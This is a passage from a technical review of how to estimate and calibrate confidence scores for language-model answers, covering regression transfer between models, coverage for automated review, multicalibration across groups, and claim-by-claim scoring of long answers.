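Sun and colleagues recommend the sub-questions where people need to see why a case received its score, but they don't claim that the sub-questions improve ranking. They argue that a breakdown makes errors visible, through an implausible answer or an unstable weight, while a set of paraphrases fails without any visible sign.

This is convincing for developers who have graded examples. They can test each sub-question separately, as Sun and colleagues did for MNLI, and rewrite or remove those that don't help. When the method collapsed for GPT-4.1 mini, they could look for the sub-questions responsible. They couldn't do this with ten paraphrases that fail together, because none of them is about a particular aspect of the decision.

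It is less convincing for someone reviewing a single case. The visible parts of the breakdowns for A and B are nearly identical, with no answer differing by more than 0.25, so the numbers can't show which score to reject. A reviewer would have to read the two sentences and judge whether semantic_entail deserved 0.90, which amounts to the original task. The breakdown does help by pointing to specific claims to check. Displaying the original 0.85 beside the new score would help more in these two cases, because the large disagreement would be a reason to check both. A single breakdown also doesn't show whether the weights are unstable.

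The logged rationales have no direct effect on the final score, because the regression uses only the number from each call. A rationale may explain why the model gave that number, but Sun and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that the rationales are faithful. They also did not test whether reviewers who see the log catch more errors.

An audit of a breakdown also assumes that the criteria are sound. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) tested LLM judges that approve or reject reports by checklist. The judges passed 96% to 100% of correct reports with six hand-written checks, but only 0% to 4% with an automatically generated checklist. Either checklist can show which checks a report failed, so rejections would look equally well documented. An organization has to grade a sample of reports itself to discover that one checklist rejects nearly all correct reports.

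### Moving a regression from one model to another

In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) also chose logistic regression because people can read its weights, but their inputs describe the language model's behavior. They alter the prompt in ways that shouldn't change the answer, such as translating it into French and back, reordering or repeating sentences, or deleting common words like "the". They then count the different meanings among the new answers and measure how much the answers' wording overlaps. An explanation based on these inputs could tell a user that the answer changed when the sentences of the source text were reordered, which anyone can verify by repeating the experiment.

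Fitted on 1,000 graded answers, the regression had an ECE of 0.01 to 0.06 on four question-answering datasets and four models, all now old. It did much worse on summaries by the small model BART, with an ECE of about 0.2 and an AUROC of 0.57. An answer counted as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, so the scores estimate the chance of passing that test, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer is true.

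On the same dataset, the inputs with the largest weights were similar across models. On SQuAD, which has questions about a passage, the top input for all four models was the overlap in wording after sentences were reordered. A weight's size depends on its input's units, so ranking inputs by weight is informative only if they share a scale. A count of meanings can run from one to five, for example, while overlap runs from 0 to 1. Still, the similarity led Pedapati and colleagues to take a regression fitted to one model's answers and try it, without refitting, on another's.

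A regression fitted to one model mostly kept its ability to rank answers when applied to another. On TriviaQA, a regression fitted to Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4's own regression. The largest losses were on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions, where the Llama regression scored 0.79 on Flan-UL2's answers, compared with 0.87 for Flan-UL2's own regression. Pedapati and colleagues note that the regression fitted to Mistral 7B often did better on other models than on Mistral itself. The other models' errors were probably easier to detect, since those models' own regressions usually did at least as well on their answers as Mistral's did.

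They suggest from these results that a single "universal" confidence model might serve many language models on a given dataset. The evidence is encouraging for ranking, but there is none for calibration, because they report ECE only for regressions applied to the language model they were fitted to. A regression's intercept partly reflects how often that model is right. Suppose a regression gives a new model's answer a score of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1, but the new model's odds of being right are twice the original model's for the same inputs. The correct score would then be 0.75. If the same held for every answer, all the scores would be too low, but AUROC would be unchanged and the displayed weights would not reveal the error.

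## When a calibrated score still fails: automated answers and differences between groups

Companies can use confidence scores to decide which answers skip human review, but a low calibration error doesn't make a score suitable for this. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared eight scores, three of which had an ECE of only 0.07. With any of those three, a company that wanted its automated answers to be 95% correct could have automated less than 1% of all its answers. A calibrated score can also be too high for one kind of question and too low for another, and the overall figures don't show this because the errors cancel out.

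### How the automation study worked

Alves and Vermeersch, who work for the consulting company Egen AI, used one small open-weight model, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They scored its answers to 10,705 questions, and 81% of the answers were right. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is in a passage. The other 164 came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. Those 164 were too few to rank the scores on their own.

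The eight scores came from six kinds of method:

- The probe is a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state, with 2,305 parameters.
- Three text classifiers read only the passage, question and answer, so they also work with closed models.
- Token probability is the length-normalized version that UQLM also offers.
- Laya is a small open-weight model that returns a probability for a typed question, such as a yes/no question, without writing any text.
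- The LLM judge is Gemma itself, which gives a reason and a probability in a separate call.
- The self-reported score is a probability that Gemma writes together with its answer.

Alves and Vermeersch trained the probe and the text classifiers on about 75,000 graded answers and used the other methods without fitting them. They didn't test weighted composites like UQLM's, and they left out consistency because it requires repeated answers to the same question. The study therefore can't show how well composites perform, but the same measurements can be applied to any score.

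### Low calibration error, almost no automation

Coverage is the share of answers a system accepts without review. The coverage figures below use the lowest threshold at which accepted answers reach the target accuracy.

| Score | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
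| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLM judge | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-reported score | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.81 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a constant score equal to the model's accuracy. A company that used it could only accept every answer, at 81% accuracy, or none. The self-reported score was also nearly constant. It took only eight distinct values, and almost all the answers had the same one. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.87 would also have an ECE of 0.07.

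The problem shows up in resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates more accurate answers from less accurate ones. Resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, which is about 0.15 here. The probe reached roughly 40% of that maximum, and the self-reported score reached less than 10%.

The LLM judge used only 13 distinct values. One threshold selected 0.5% of answers, of which at least 97% were correct, but at any lower threshold, accuracy among the selected answers fell below 90%.

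Laya's scores varied continuously and its reliability diagram stayed close to the diagonal, so its low ECE did not come from giving every answer nearly the same score. But too many of its highest-scoring answers were wrong, so coverage fell from 57.3% at the 90% target to 0.2% at the 95% target.

AUROC doesn't determine coverage either. Token probability and all three text classifiers each had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%. Coverage at a strict accuracy target depends on how many errors are near the top of the ranking.

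The choice of score also affects how many answers reviewers must check and how many of those are wrong. With the probe and a 95% target, 43% of the answers sent to review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. With the random forest, many more answers were sent to review, and only 24% of them were wrong.

The poor result for self-reported confidence may be specific to such a small model. Meyer and colleagues found that self-reported confidence ranked the answers of much newer models very well. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three signals across seven models that graded students' short answers. Self-reported confidence was the best calibrated, but the best runs could automate only about 11% to 20% of the grading at a 5% error rate.

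### Why the probe's scores were too low

The probe ranked answers best but was badly calibrated because its scores were too low. Alves and Vermeersch identify two causes, both in training.

One is the weighting of the training examples. About three quarters of the training answers were correct, so the researchers gave each correct answer about a third of the weight of an incorrect one. This made both classes count equally, but it also changed what the output means. If answers of a certain kind are right with probability q, the score p that minimizes the weighted loss satisfies

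p / (1 − p) = w × q / (1 − q)

where w is the weight on correct answers. With w = 1/3, answers that are right 90% of the time have their odds cut from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, which is a score of 0.75. Answers that are right 75% of the time get 0.50.

The other cause is a difference in grading. Each SQuAD training question had one reference answer, while the validation questions had 1.7 different ones on average, which made an answer more likely to be graded correct. Grading the validation answers against a single reference lowered accuracy from 81% to 74% and cut the probe's reliability term by about half.

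Platt scaling corrected both problems. Adding ln 3 to the logit of each score would be enough to undo the weighting, and the fitted curve can also adjust for the more lenient grading. The probe's ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of any method.

The other scores also became well calibrated, with an ECE of at most 0.02, but the self-reported score's Brier score stayed at 0.15. Platt scaling doesn't change how a score ranks the answers, so it couldn't raise any score's coverage. It makes the probe's threshold easier to interpret, but the probe could already automate 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy before recalibration, with a threshold of 0.53.

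Recalibrating a weak score can hide how poorly it separates right answers from wrong ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) applied Platt scaling to scores for computer-generated code changes. Afterward, scores based on one average probability for the whole output tended to fall into a single bin, which is close to giving every answer the base rate.

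### The same threshold on unfamiliar questions

A threshold chosen on one set of answers may miss its target on another, even when both come from the same source. Alves and Vermeersch tested this by choosing thresholds on nine tenths of the answers and applying them to the rest. The probe still met every target, with 61.9% coverage at the 95% accuracy target. One text classifier, set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2%, so its error rate was 5.8%, almost twice the intended 3%.

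They then applied the probe without refitting to 8,724 questions from six other datasets, all of which supply a passage. Gemma answered 65% of these correctly. The probe still ranked answers best on every dataset, with an average AUROC of 0.82. But with the threshold still at 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

Choosing a new threshold could restore 95% accuracy, but would cut coverage to 20.7%, a third of its original level. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same answers they tested it on. No other method exceeded 0.4% coverage. The drop has at least two causes: the model made more mistakes, and the probe was worse at telling them from correct answers. The study can't separate their effects.

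The effect of the fixed threshold varied widely between datasets. The table's figures for coverage and for the accuracy of rejected answers are derived from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Dataset | Accuracy, all answers | Accepted at 0.5 | Accuracy, accepted | Accuracy, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and TruthfulQA | 81% | 65% | 95% | 55% |
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 82% | 94% | 27% |
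| TextbookQA | 62% | 15% | 89% | 57% |
| DROP | 50% | 32% | 75% | 38% |

On TextbookQA, a set of questions about school science texts, the probe rejected 85% of the answers, and most of the rejected answers were correct. On DROP, which requires reasoning about several facts in a passage, a quarter of the answers it accepted were wrong. Raising the threshold for every dataset would help with DROP but send even more correct TextbookQA answers to review.

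Alves and Vermeersch don't report ECE on the six datasets, so their results don't show how much calibration the probe lost or whether the Platt scaling fitted on SQuAD would still work.

### Calibrated overall and wrong in every group

A score can be perfectly calibrated on the data as a whole but miscalibrated for particular kinds of question. Suppose a system answers 50 questions about state capitals and 50 about academic citations, and gives every answer a score of 0.7. It gets 90% of the capital questions and 50% of the citation questions right. Overall accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero, but the score is 0.2 too low for questions about capitals and 0.2 too high for those about citations.

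Ordinary recalibration can't fix this, because any function of the score alone gives all 100 answers the same new score. If the system also knows which group each question belongs to, it can assign one group 0.9 and the other 0.5. The Brier score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17 and AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.74, so correcting by group can improve discrimination as well as calibration. A company that requires 90% accuracy could automate half of the answers instead of none.

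Real models can produce this pattern because their confidence doesn't change enough with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested commercially available models in a preregistered study and found that they were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A user who asks mostly hard questions would see inflated scores even if the overall average were correct.

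*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) divides questions and answers into groups of similar meaning and recalibrates each group separately. A text encoder turns each question-and-answer pair into a vector, and an algorithm repeatedly splits the space of vectors into smaller regions. Small regions may contain too few graded answers for a reliable correction, so a second version first fits a smoother curve that shares information between regions. The methods improved calibration within groups by about 10% to 40%, and performance by up to 30% when the system could decline to answer.

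### How multicalibration corrects overlapping groups

Manggala and colleagues put each answer in exactly one group, but a question can be about mathematics, require advanced knowledge and be ambiguous all at once. Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. For every group g and score s,

P(correct | score = s, answer in g) = s

The idea comes from research on fairness, where the groups are often explicit in the data, such as sex or race. Language-model prompts don't come with such labels. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) creates groups either by clustering prompts by meaning, using a text encoder, or by asking a language model which categories a question falls into, such as "Basic Arithmetic" or "Common Misconceptions". The categories are easier to understand than the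 clusters, but they require extra model calls and the model may assign them wrongly.

When groups overlap, correcting the scores for one group can make them less accurate for another, so the basic algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it takes every combination of a group and a score value and multiplies the squared gap between score and accuracy by that combination's share of the answers. It then replaces the score with the observed accuracy in the combination where this product is largest. It repeats this until the remaining gaps are small.

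In the example below, four equally common kinds of question all start at 0.70, and the list contains two groups, "advanced" and "math".

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, not math | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Basic math | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Advanced, not math | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
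| Advanced math | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Advanced questions have an average accuracy of 0.55, so the first round lowers the scores for both kinds to 0.55. This worsens the score for advanced questions outside math, and the third round restores it. Basic questions outside math are never corrected because they belong to neither group. A developer can prevent this by adding a group that contains every question.

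Each round lowers the Brier score on the answers used for fitting, but not necessarily on new ones. A combination such as "advanced math answers scored 0.55" may contain only a few graded answers, so its observed accuracy may be due to chance. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this overfitting by correcting the scores of larger sets, such as all answers in a group with scores up to 0.55. They also use a smooth curve instead of a constant shift, and stop when the error on a separate set of answers no longer falls.

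### How much groups add to ordinary recalibration

Detommaso and colleagues tested four models, all now old. They measured error on known topics as the squared gap between score and accuracy within each topic. The last column of this table shows the average of their figures over 16 topics of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Method | Uses groups | Brier, MMLU | Brier, TriviaQA | Topic error, MMLU |
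|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.091 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.032 |
| Linear scaling | No | 0.228 | 0.201 | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | Yes | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.041 |
| Improved multicalibration | Yes | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.023 |

Linear scaling, which uses the same formula as Platt scaling, achieved more than 95% of the improvement in Brier score without using any groups. Basic multicalibration did worse than linear scaling, which illustrates the danger of overfitting. The improved version had the lowest topic error of the methods in the table on ten of the 16 topics, including law and medicine. Its average advantage over linear scaling was small, although Detommaso and colleagues say that methods using the groups substantially outperform those that don't.

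Later work found a larger benefit. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started from the P(True) scores of Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning. They formed topic groups by clustering and added groups based on the model's reasoning. A second model read each chain of reasoning and answered ten questions, such as whether the reasoning treated two answers as plausible or corrected an earlier claim.

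Grouping the answers this way revealed an error that calibration by topic had missed. Among answers about computer security with topic-calibrated scores between 0.7 and 0.8, mean confidence (76.1%) was close to accuracy (74.7%). But accuracy was only 50.0% when the reasoning included several plausible answers and 90.6% when it didn't, while mean confidence was about 76% in both cases. This is nearly the same pattern as in the example of capitals and citations, although we can infer from the published figures that it is based on fewer than 100 answers.

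The table compares corrections on new answers from MMLU and PopQA, a set of factual questions. The model answered only 21% of the PopQA questions correctly. Worst-topic error is the squared gap in the topic with the poorest calibration.

| Groups used | Brier, MMLU | Brier, PopQA | Worst topic, MMLU | Worst topic, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.748 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.148 | 0.061 | 0.436 |
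| Topics | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.090 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.029 | 0.192 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.030 | 0.096 |

On PopQA, correcting the confidence scores for all answers together left a squared error of 0.436 in the worst topic, or a typical gap of about 66 percentage points. The average over topics was 0.041, so reporting only the average would have hidden this error. Using topics in the correction reduced the worst gap to about 30 points, which is still large.

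The method doesn't require the written reasoning to be faithful. The correction works if answers whose reasoning expresses doubt are wrong more often than their scores imply, whether or not that doubt influenced the answer. The corrected score is a composite of P(True) and features of the reasoning.

### Languages and users as groups

Groups can also be defined by the language of a question or by the information it contains about the person asking. The evidence on language is mixed. *Zuse* (2026) presents models designed to make decisions in European languages and reports that their low overall calibration error hides differences between groups. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.015 across 26 languages, close to the 0.014 expected from chance. Calibration did vary by task, so *Zuse* recommends recalibrating for a new task and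 says a new language on a familiar task needs less recalibration.

That conclusion may not apply to models built mainly for English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a model's last layer, where most systems read confidence, was best calibrated for English, but that slightly earlier layers were better calibrated for nearly all other languages.

In *Calibrated?* (2026), researchers added harmless details about patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions. Accuracy fell for most models, and confidence fell too, but the Brier score got worse. The paper concludes that confidence fell too little to keep the models calibrated. A worse Brier score is weak evidence for this on its own, because the score also changes with accuracy. But the loss of accuracy alone is a good reason to test such questions separately before using a confidence score to decide which answers a doctor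 should check.

### When a correction makes new scores worse

Fedorova and colleagues also fitted corrections on one dataset and applied them to another, with the same model and the same P(True) scores. A correction fitted on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, worked almost as well on MMLU as one fitted on MMLU itself. A correction fitted on PopQA made the scores much worse. Without groups, it raised the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233 to 0.439 and the average squared error within topics from 0.106 to 0.322.

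The likely reason is that the model answered 21% of PopQA questions correctly but 83% of MMLU questions. A correction that is right for PopQA lowers most scores sharply, which makes them far too low on MMLU. Topic groups helped very little, with a Brier score of 0.432. Groups based only on reasoning did better, at 0.240, but that was still slightly worse than the raw scores.

Reasoning groups probably transfer better because expressions of doubt mean much the same thing in any dataset, while a cluster of trivia topics may not match any of the questions in an exam. Corrections using both kinds of group improved on the raw scores in 11 of the 12 transfers between four datasets. All four are question-answering benchmarks, so the result may not hold for tasks such as writing code.

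### What a test of a composite score should report

Developers should test a composite score's calibration, discrimination and coverage, and check how it performs across groups and on unfamiliar data. All of these tests should use graded answers that were not used to fit the weights, the recalibration curve or the threshold. Developers should compare the results with those of the best single signal and of a constant score equal to the model's accuracy.

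Reports of coverage should also give the accuracy target, the accuracy achieved on new answers and the size of the largest group of tied scores. That group can be large. *Beveridge* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of open-weight decision models, reports that the general-purpose models they tested gave the same maximum confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers.

Developers can use the known weaknesses of each signal to choose which groups to test. If a composite uses consistency, they should test questions with several correct answers separately, because Wang and colleagues found that consistency is lower on such questions. If it uses exact matches, they should test long answers separately. Accuracy estimates are less precise for small groups. With 100 graded answers and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points between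 score and accuracy could easily be chance.

The test on unfamiliar data should first keep the weights, recalibration curve and threshold fixed, as they will be when users' questions change. *Beveridge* gives an example from customer support requests, a domain outside the models' training. One model gave 98.8% of its answers a confidence of at least 0.8, but only 88.3% of those were right. A company that required 95% accuracy would have to grade answers to some of its own support requests to find out that the model fell short.

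## Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A short answer is usually either right or wrong, but a biography can be right about a person's career and wrong about the birth date. A score of 0.8 for such a text could mean that about 80% of its statements are true, or that there is an 80% chance that all of them are. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) defines an answer's factuality as the share of its claims that are true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that aims instead for an answer with no false claims. The share may be enough for someone who wants an overview, but someone about to publish the text needs every statement to be true.

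### Ten claims at 0.95

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with a calibrated score of 0.95. The mean and minimum scores are both 0.95. The mean is a good estimate of the share of true claims, because 9.5 of the ten will be true on average. But if errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To raise that chance to 0.95, each claim would need a score of about 0.995.

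The chance also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same answers:

| How errors occur | Average share true | Chance that all ten are true |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same answer | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Independently | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Half of the risk is shared | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| All ten claims fail together | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the first row, ten separate risks of 5% add up to 50%. In the third, the model gets every claim wrong in 2.5% of answers, for instance by confusing the subject with a namesake, and its other errors are independent. The last row is the only one where the lowest claim score equals the chance that every claim is true. That chance can't exceed the lowest score, so the lowest score is a best case.

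Splitting an answer into claims can produce claims that depend on one another. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt whose first example breaks a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into eight claims. Three of them are that he was the command module pilot, that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969. If the last is true, so are the other two. If each claim scores 0.95, multiplying the scores gives 0.86, but the chance that all three are true is 0.95.

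### Do errors cluster in real answers?

The evidence suggests that errors cluster in certain answers, though the studies measure different things. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that answers with no errors so far usually stayed correct, while answers that were mostly wrong so far kept failing. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found almost no correlation between errors in one claim and errors in the claims that followed. But that calculation subtracts each answer's error rate, so it can't show whether some answers are much worse than others. Both results could hold if errors concentrate in certain answers but don't follow one another closely within them.

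*From Architecture to Output* (2026) tested the effect of an early mistake by replacing it and letting the model continue. Replacing it with the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact helped about as much, so the later errors didn't depend simply on whether the early fact was true.

Clustering also affects calibration tests. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) points out that standard metrics treat claims as independent. However, a thousand claims from 40 answers are weaker evidence than a thousand claims from separate answers. To estimate the chance that an answer is free of errors without assuming independence, a developer can grade whole answers and calibrate a combined score against whether every claim was true.

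### A pipeline for scoring claims

Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline:

1. The model writes an answer and, optionally, several more samples.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracts claims of at most 15 words, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. A verifier checks each claim. It can be a language model, a system that retrieves documents or a web search.
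4. The system turns the result into a number from 0 to 1 and can mix it with consistency.
5. Temperature or Platt scaling, fitted on held-out data, adjusts the claim scores, and their mean or minimum gives a score for the whole answer if one is needed.

The mixture in step 4 is

conf(c) = α × freq(c) + (1 − α) × ver(c)

where freq is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim and ver is the verifier's score. BSDetector combines its two signals in the same way, but for a whole answer.

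The experiments don't test outside evidence. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, ver comes from a confidence phrase, with "very low" counting as 0 and "very high" as 1. For the three small open-weight models, it is the length-normalized token probability of the claim. Abbasli and colleagues estimate that the method takes about six model calls per question, but that excludes the extra samples freq requires.

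### Calibration before and after

Abbasli and colleagues used 1,500 test questions from TriviaQA and half of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Answers contained about three to six claims on average, so they were short compared with a biography. The baselines included token probability for the whole answer, with and without post-hoc calibration, and verbalized confidence. Two others were HalluMeasure, which labels each claim by whether evidence supports it, and LMvsLM, in which one model cross-examines another. These are some of the ECE results:

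| Model and dataset | Whole answer, raw | Whole answer, temperature-scaled | Claim-level method | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 | 1.0 |
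| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.376 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.419 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 | 0.0 |

The paper's figures for Llama and Mistral contradict its statement that the claim-level method had a substantially lower ECE on TriviaQA than the uncalibrated baseline for every model. The method had a lower ECE than the raw whole-answer score in two of the eight rows, and a lower ECE than the temperature-scaled score in only one. In that one row, for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, its discrimination was worse, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.77 for the whole-answer score, and its Brier score was also worse.

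These comparisons don't isolate the effect of calibrating claims. The paper doesn't report ECE for the same claim scores before and after scaling, and it's unclear whether the claim-level rows count claims or whole answers.

It also doesn't compare the mixed score with the verifier alone, so readers can't tell what the verifier would have scored by itself in the seven rows with α above zero. Only three rows mix the two signals. The others use either consistency alone (α = 1.0) or the verifier alone (α = 0.0, which is also the default when no tuning was possible).

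The reported score for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA has an α of zero, so agreement between samples played no part in it. The failure came from the verifier accepting false claims, although Abbasli and colleagues attribute it to the model's samples all agreeing on a misconception. Cross-examination did much better in the same setting, with an ECE of 0.112.

### Does mixing help?

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* makes the missing comparison on an older model, Llama 3 8B. The model acts as its own verifier, rating each claim from 0 to 10. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC, for individual claims in biographies and in two sets of answers on broader topics.

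| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 0.100 / 0.83 | 0.085 / 0.77 | 0.111 / 0.82 |
| Self-rating alone | 0.268 / 0.71 | 0.035 / 0.67 | 0.053 / 0.80 |
| Weighted average | 0.109 / 0.84 | 0.033 / 0.80 | 0.051 / 0.87 |
| Average adjusted for disagreement | 0.041 / 0.85 | 0.034 / 0.80 | 0.043 / 0.88 |

The weighted average beat the self-rating on every measure, although its ECE was barely lower on two of the three datasets. Discrimination improved more. On biographies, the average was slightly worse calibrated than consistency alone.

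The adjusted version changes the weights according to the difference d between the two scores. This amounts to subtracting γd² from the weighted average, where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. With equal weights and γ = 0.1, scores of 0 and 1 give 0.40, while scores of 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.496. A plain average would be 0.50 in both cases, so it wouldn't show that the first pair disagrees more.

The study also found that scores were worse calibrated for claims than for whole answers. Consistency scores for biographies had an ECE of 0.100 for claims but 0.056 for whole answers, where each answer's score was the mean of its claims' scores. Averaging lets a claim scored too high offset another scored too low, so good calibration for whole answers doesn't show that a reader can trust the score beside each claim.

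### The UQLM team's test on longer answers

Bouchard and colleagues tested claim scores on texts closer to what people ask chatbots to write. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The biographies averaged 22 to 24 claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every claim against the subject's Wikipedia article.

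The simplest score, entailment, is the average probability that a sampled answer entails the claim. Closeness and PageRank come from a graph that links each claim to the sampled answers that support it. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Claim score | Biographies: AUROC | Biographies: ECE | Science and geography: AUROC | Science and geography: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
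| Closeness | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| PageRank | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

PageRank ranked claims about as well as entailment, but its values were useless as probabilities. They add up to 1 across the whole graph, so each claim gets a tiny number even when it is almost certainly true.

For whole answers, the mean of the claim scores correlated better with the share of true claims than the minimum did, by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This test favors the mean because the share of true claims is also an average. It doesn't show which score is better at finding answers that contain any error. Bouchard and colleagues say the minimum may be preferable where a single unsupported claim matters.

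They also removed low-scoring claims and had a model rewrite the answer from the rest. Dropping the lower-scoring half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90. That would leave around 11 claims per biography, and if errors were independent, about 31% of the shortened biographies would have no errors. The rewritten text may seem more certain than it should, because readers no longer see the doubtful claims.

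The study concludes that a threshold tuned on one dataset works on the other with little loss, but the evidence is weak because it rests on F1. For Llama 4, a threshold tuned on science and geography had an F1 of 0.812 on biographies, compared with 0.840 for one tuned on biographies. Accepting every biography claim would have scored about 0.81, since 69% were correct.

### Filtering for an answer with no errors

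Conformal filtering, the method that Chen and colleagues examine, sets its threshold to limit the chance that any false claim remains. For each graded question, it finds the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. To meet a 90% target, it then picks a threshold high enough for about 90% of those questions. If new questions resemble the graded ones, at least 90% of filtered answers will contain only true claims, even if errors within an answer depend on one another.

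Under the guarantee, an empty answer counts as a success. In the ten-claim example, all the scores are equal, so any threshold keeps either all ten claims or none. Chen and colleagues found that strict targets often produced empty answers, and that the guarantee failed when the questions changed or distracting material was present.

Their experiments also tested outside evidence as a signal. Small entailment models that compared each claim with a reference text matched or outperformed language models asked to score the claim, using less than a hundredth of the computation. However, the researchers supplied a reference sufficient to answer each question, so the result doesn't cover cases where a search finds the wrong page or nothing.

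### What a list of claims explains

If an answer's score is the mean of its claim scores, the list of those scores is a faithful explanation of it and shows a reviewer which claims to check. The reviewer needs the list to distinguish ten claims at 0.86 from nine at 0.95 and one at 0.05, because both have a mean of 0.86.

In a sample output that Bouchard and Chauhan publish for UQLM, the claim that Suthida Bajrasudhabimalalakshana was born on June 3, 1978 has an entailment score of 0.955 and a label showing that the system kept it. The score means that other answers from the same model supported the date, not that anyone looked it up.

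The list may also misrepresent the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared four extraction methods, including their own, Claimify, on answers from Microsoft Copilot:

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable content captured |
|---|---|---|
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
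| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |

VeriScore added the fewest unfounded claims but missed 44% of the checkable content. A false statement that the extractor misses can't lower the mean or the minimum, so the answer may score well despite the error. In other checks, Abbasli and colleagues estimate from 50 examples that extraction errors affect up to 8–12% of claims, while Bouchard and colleagues found one unfaithful claim among 410 and three missing claims.

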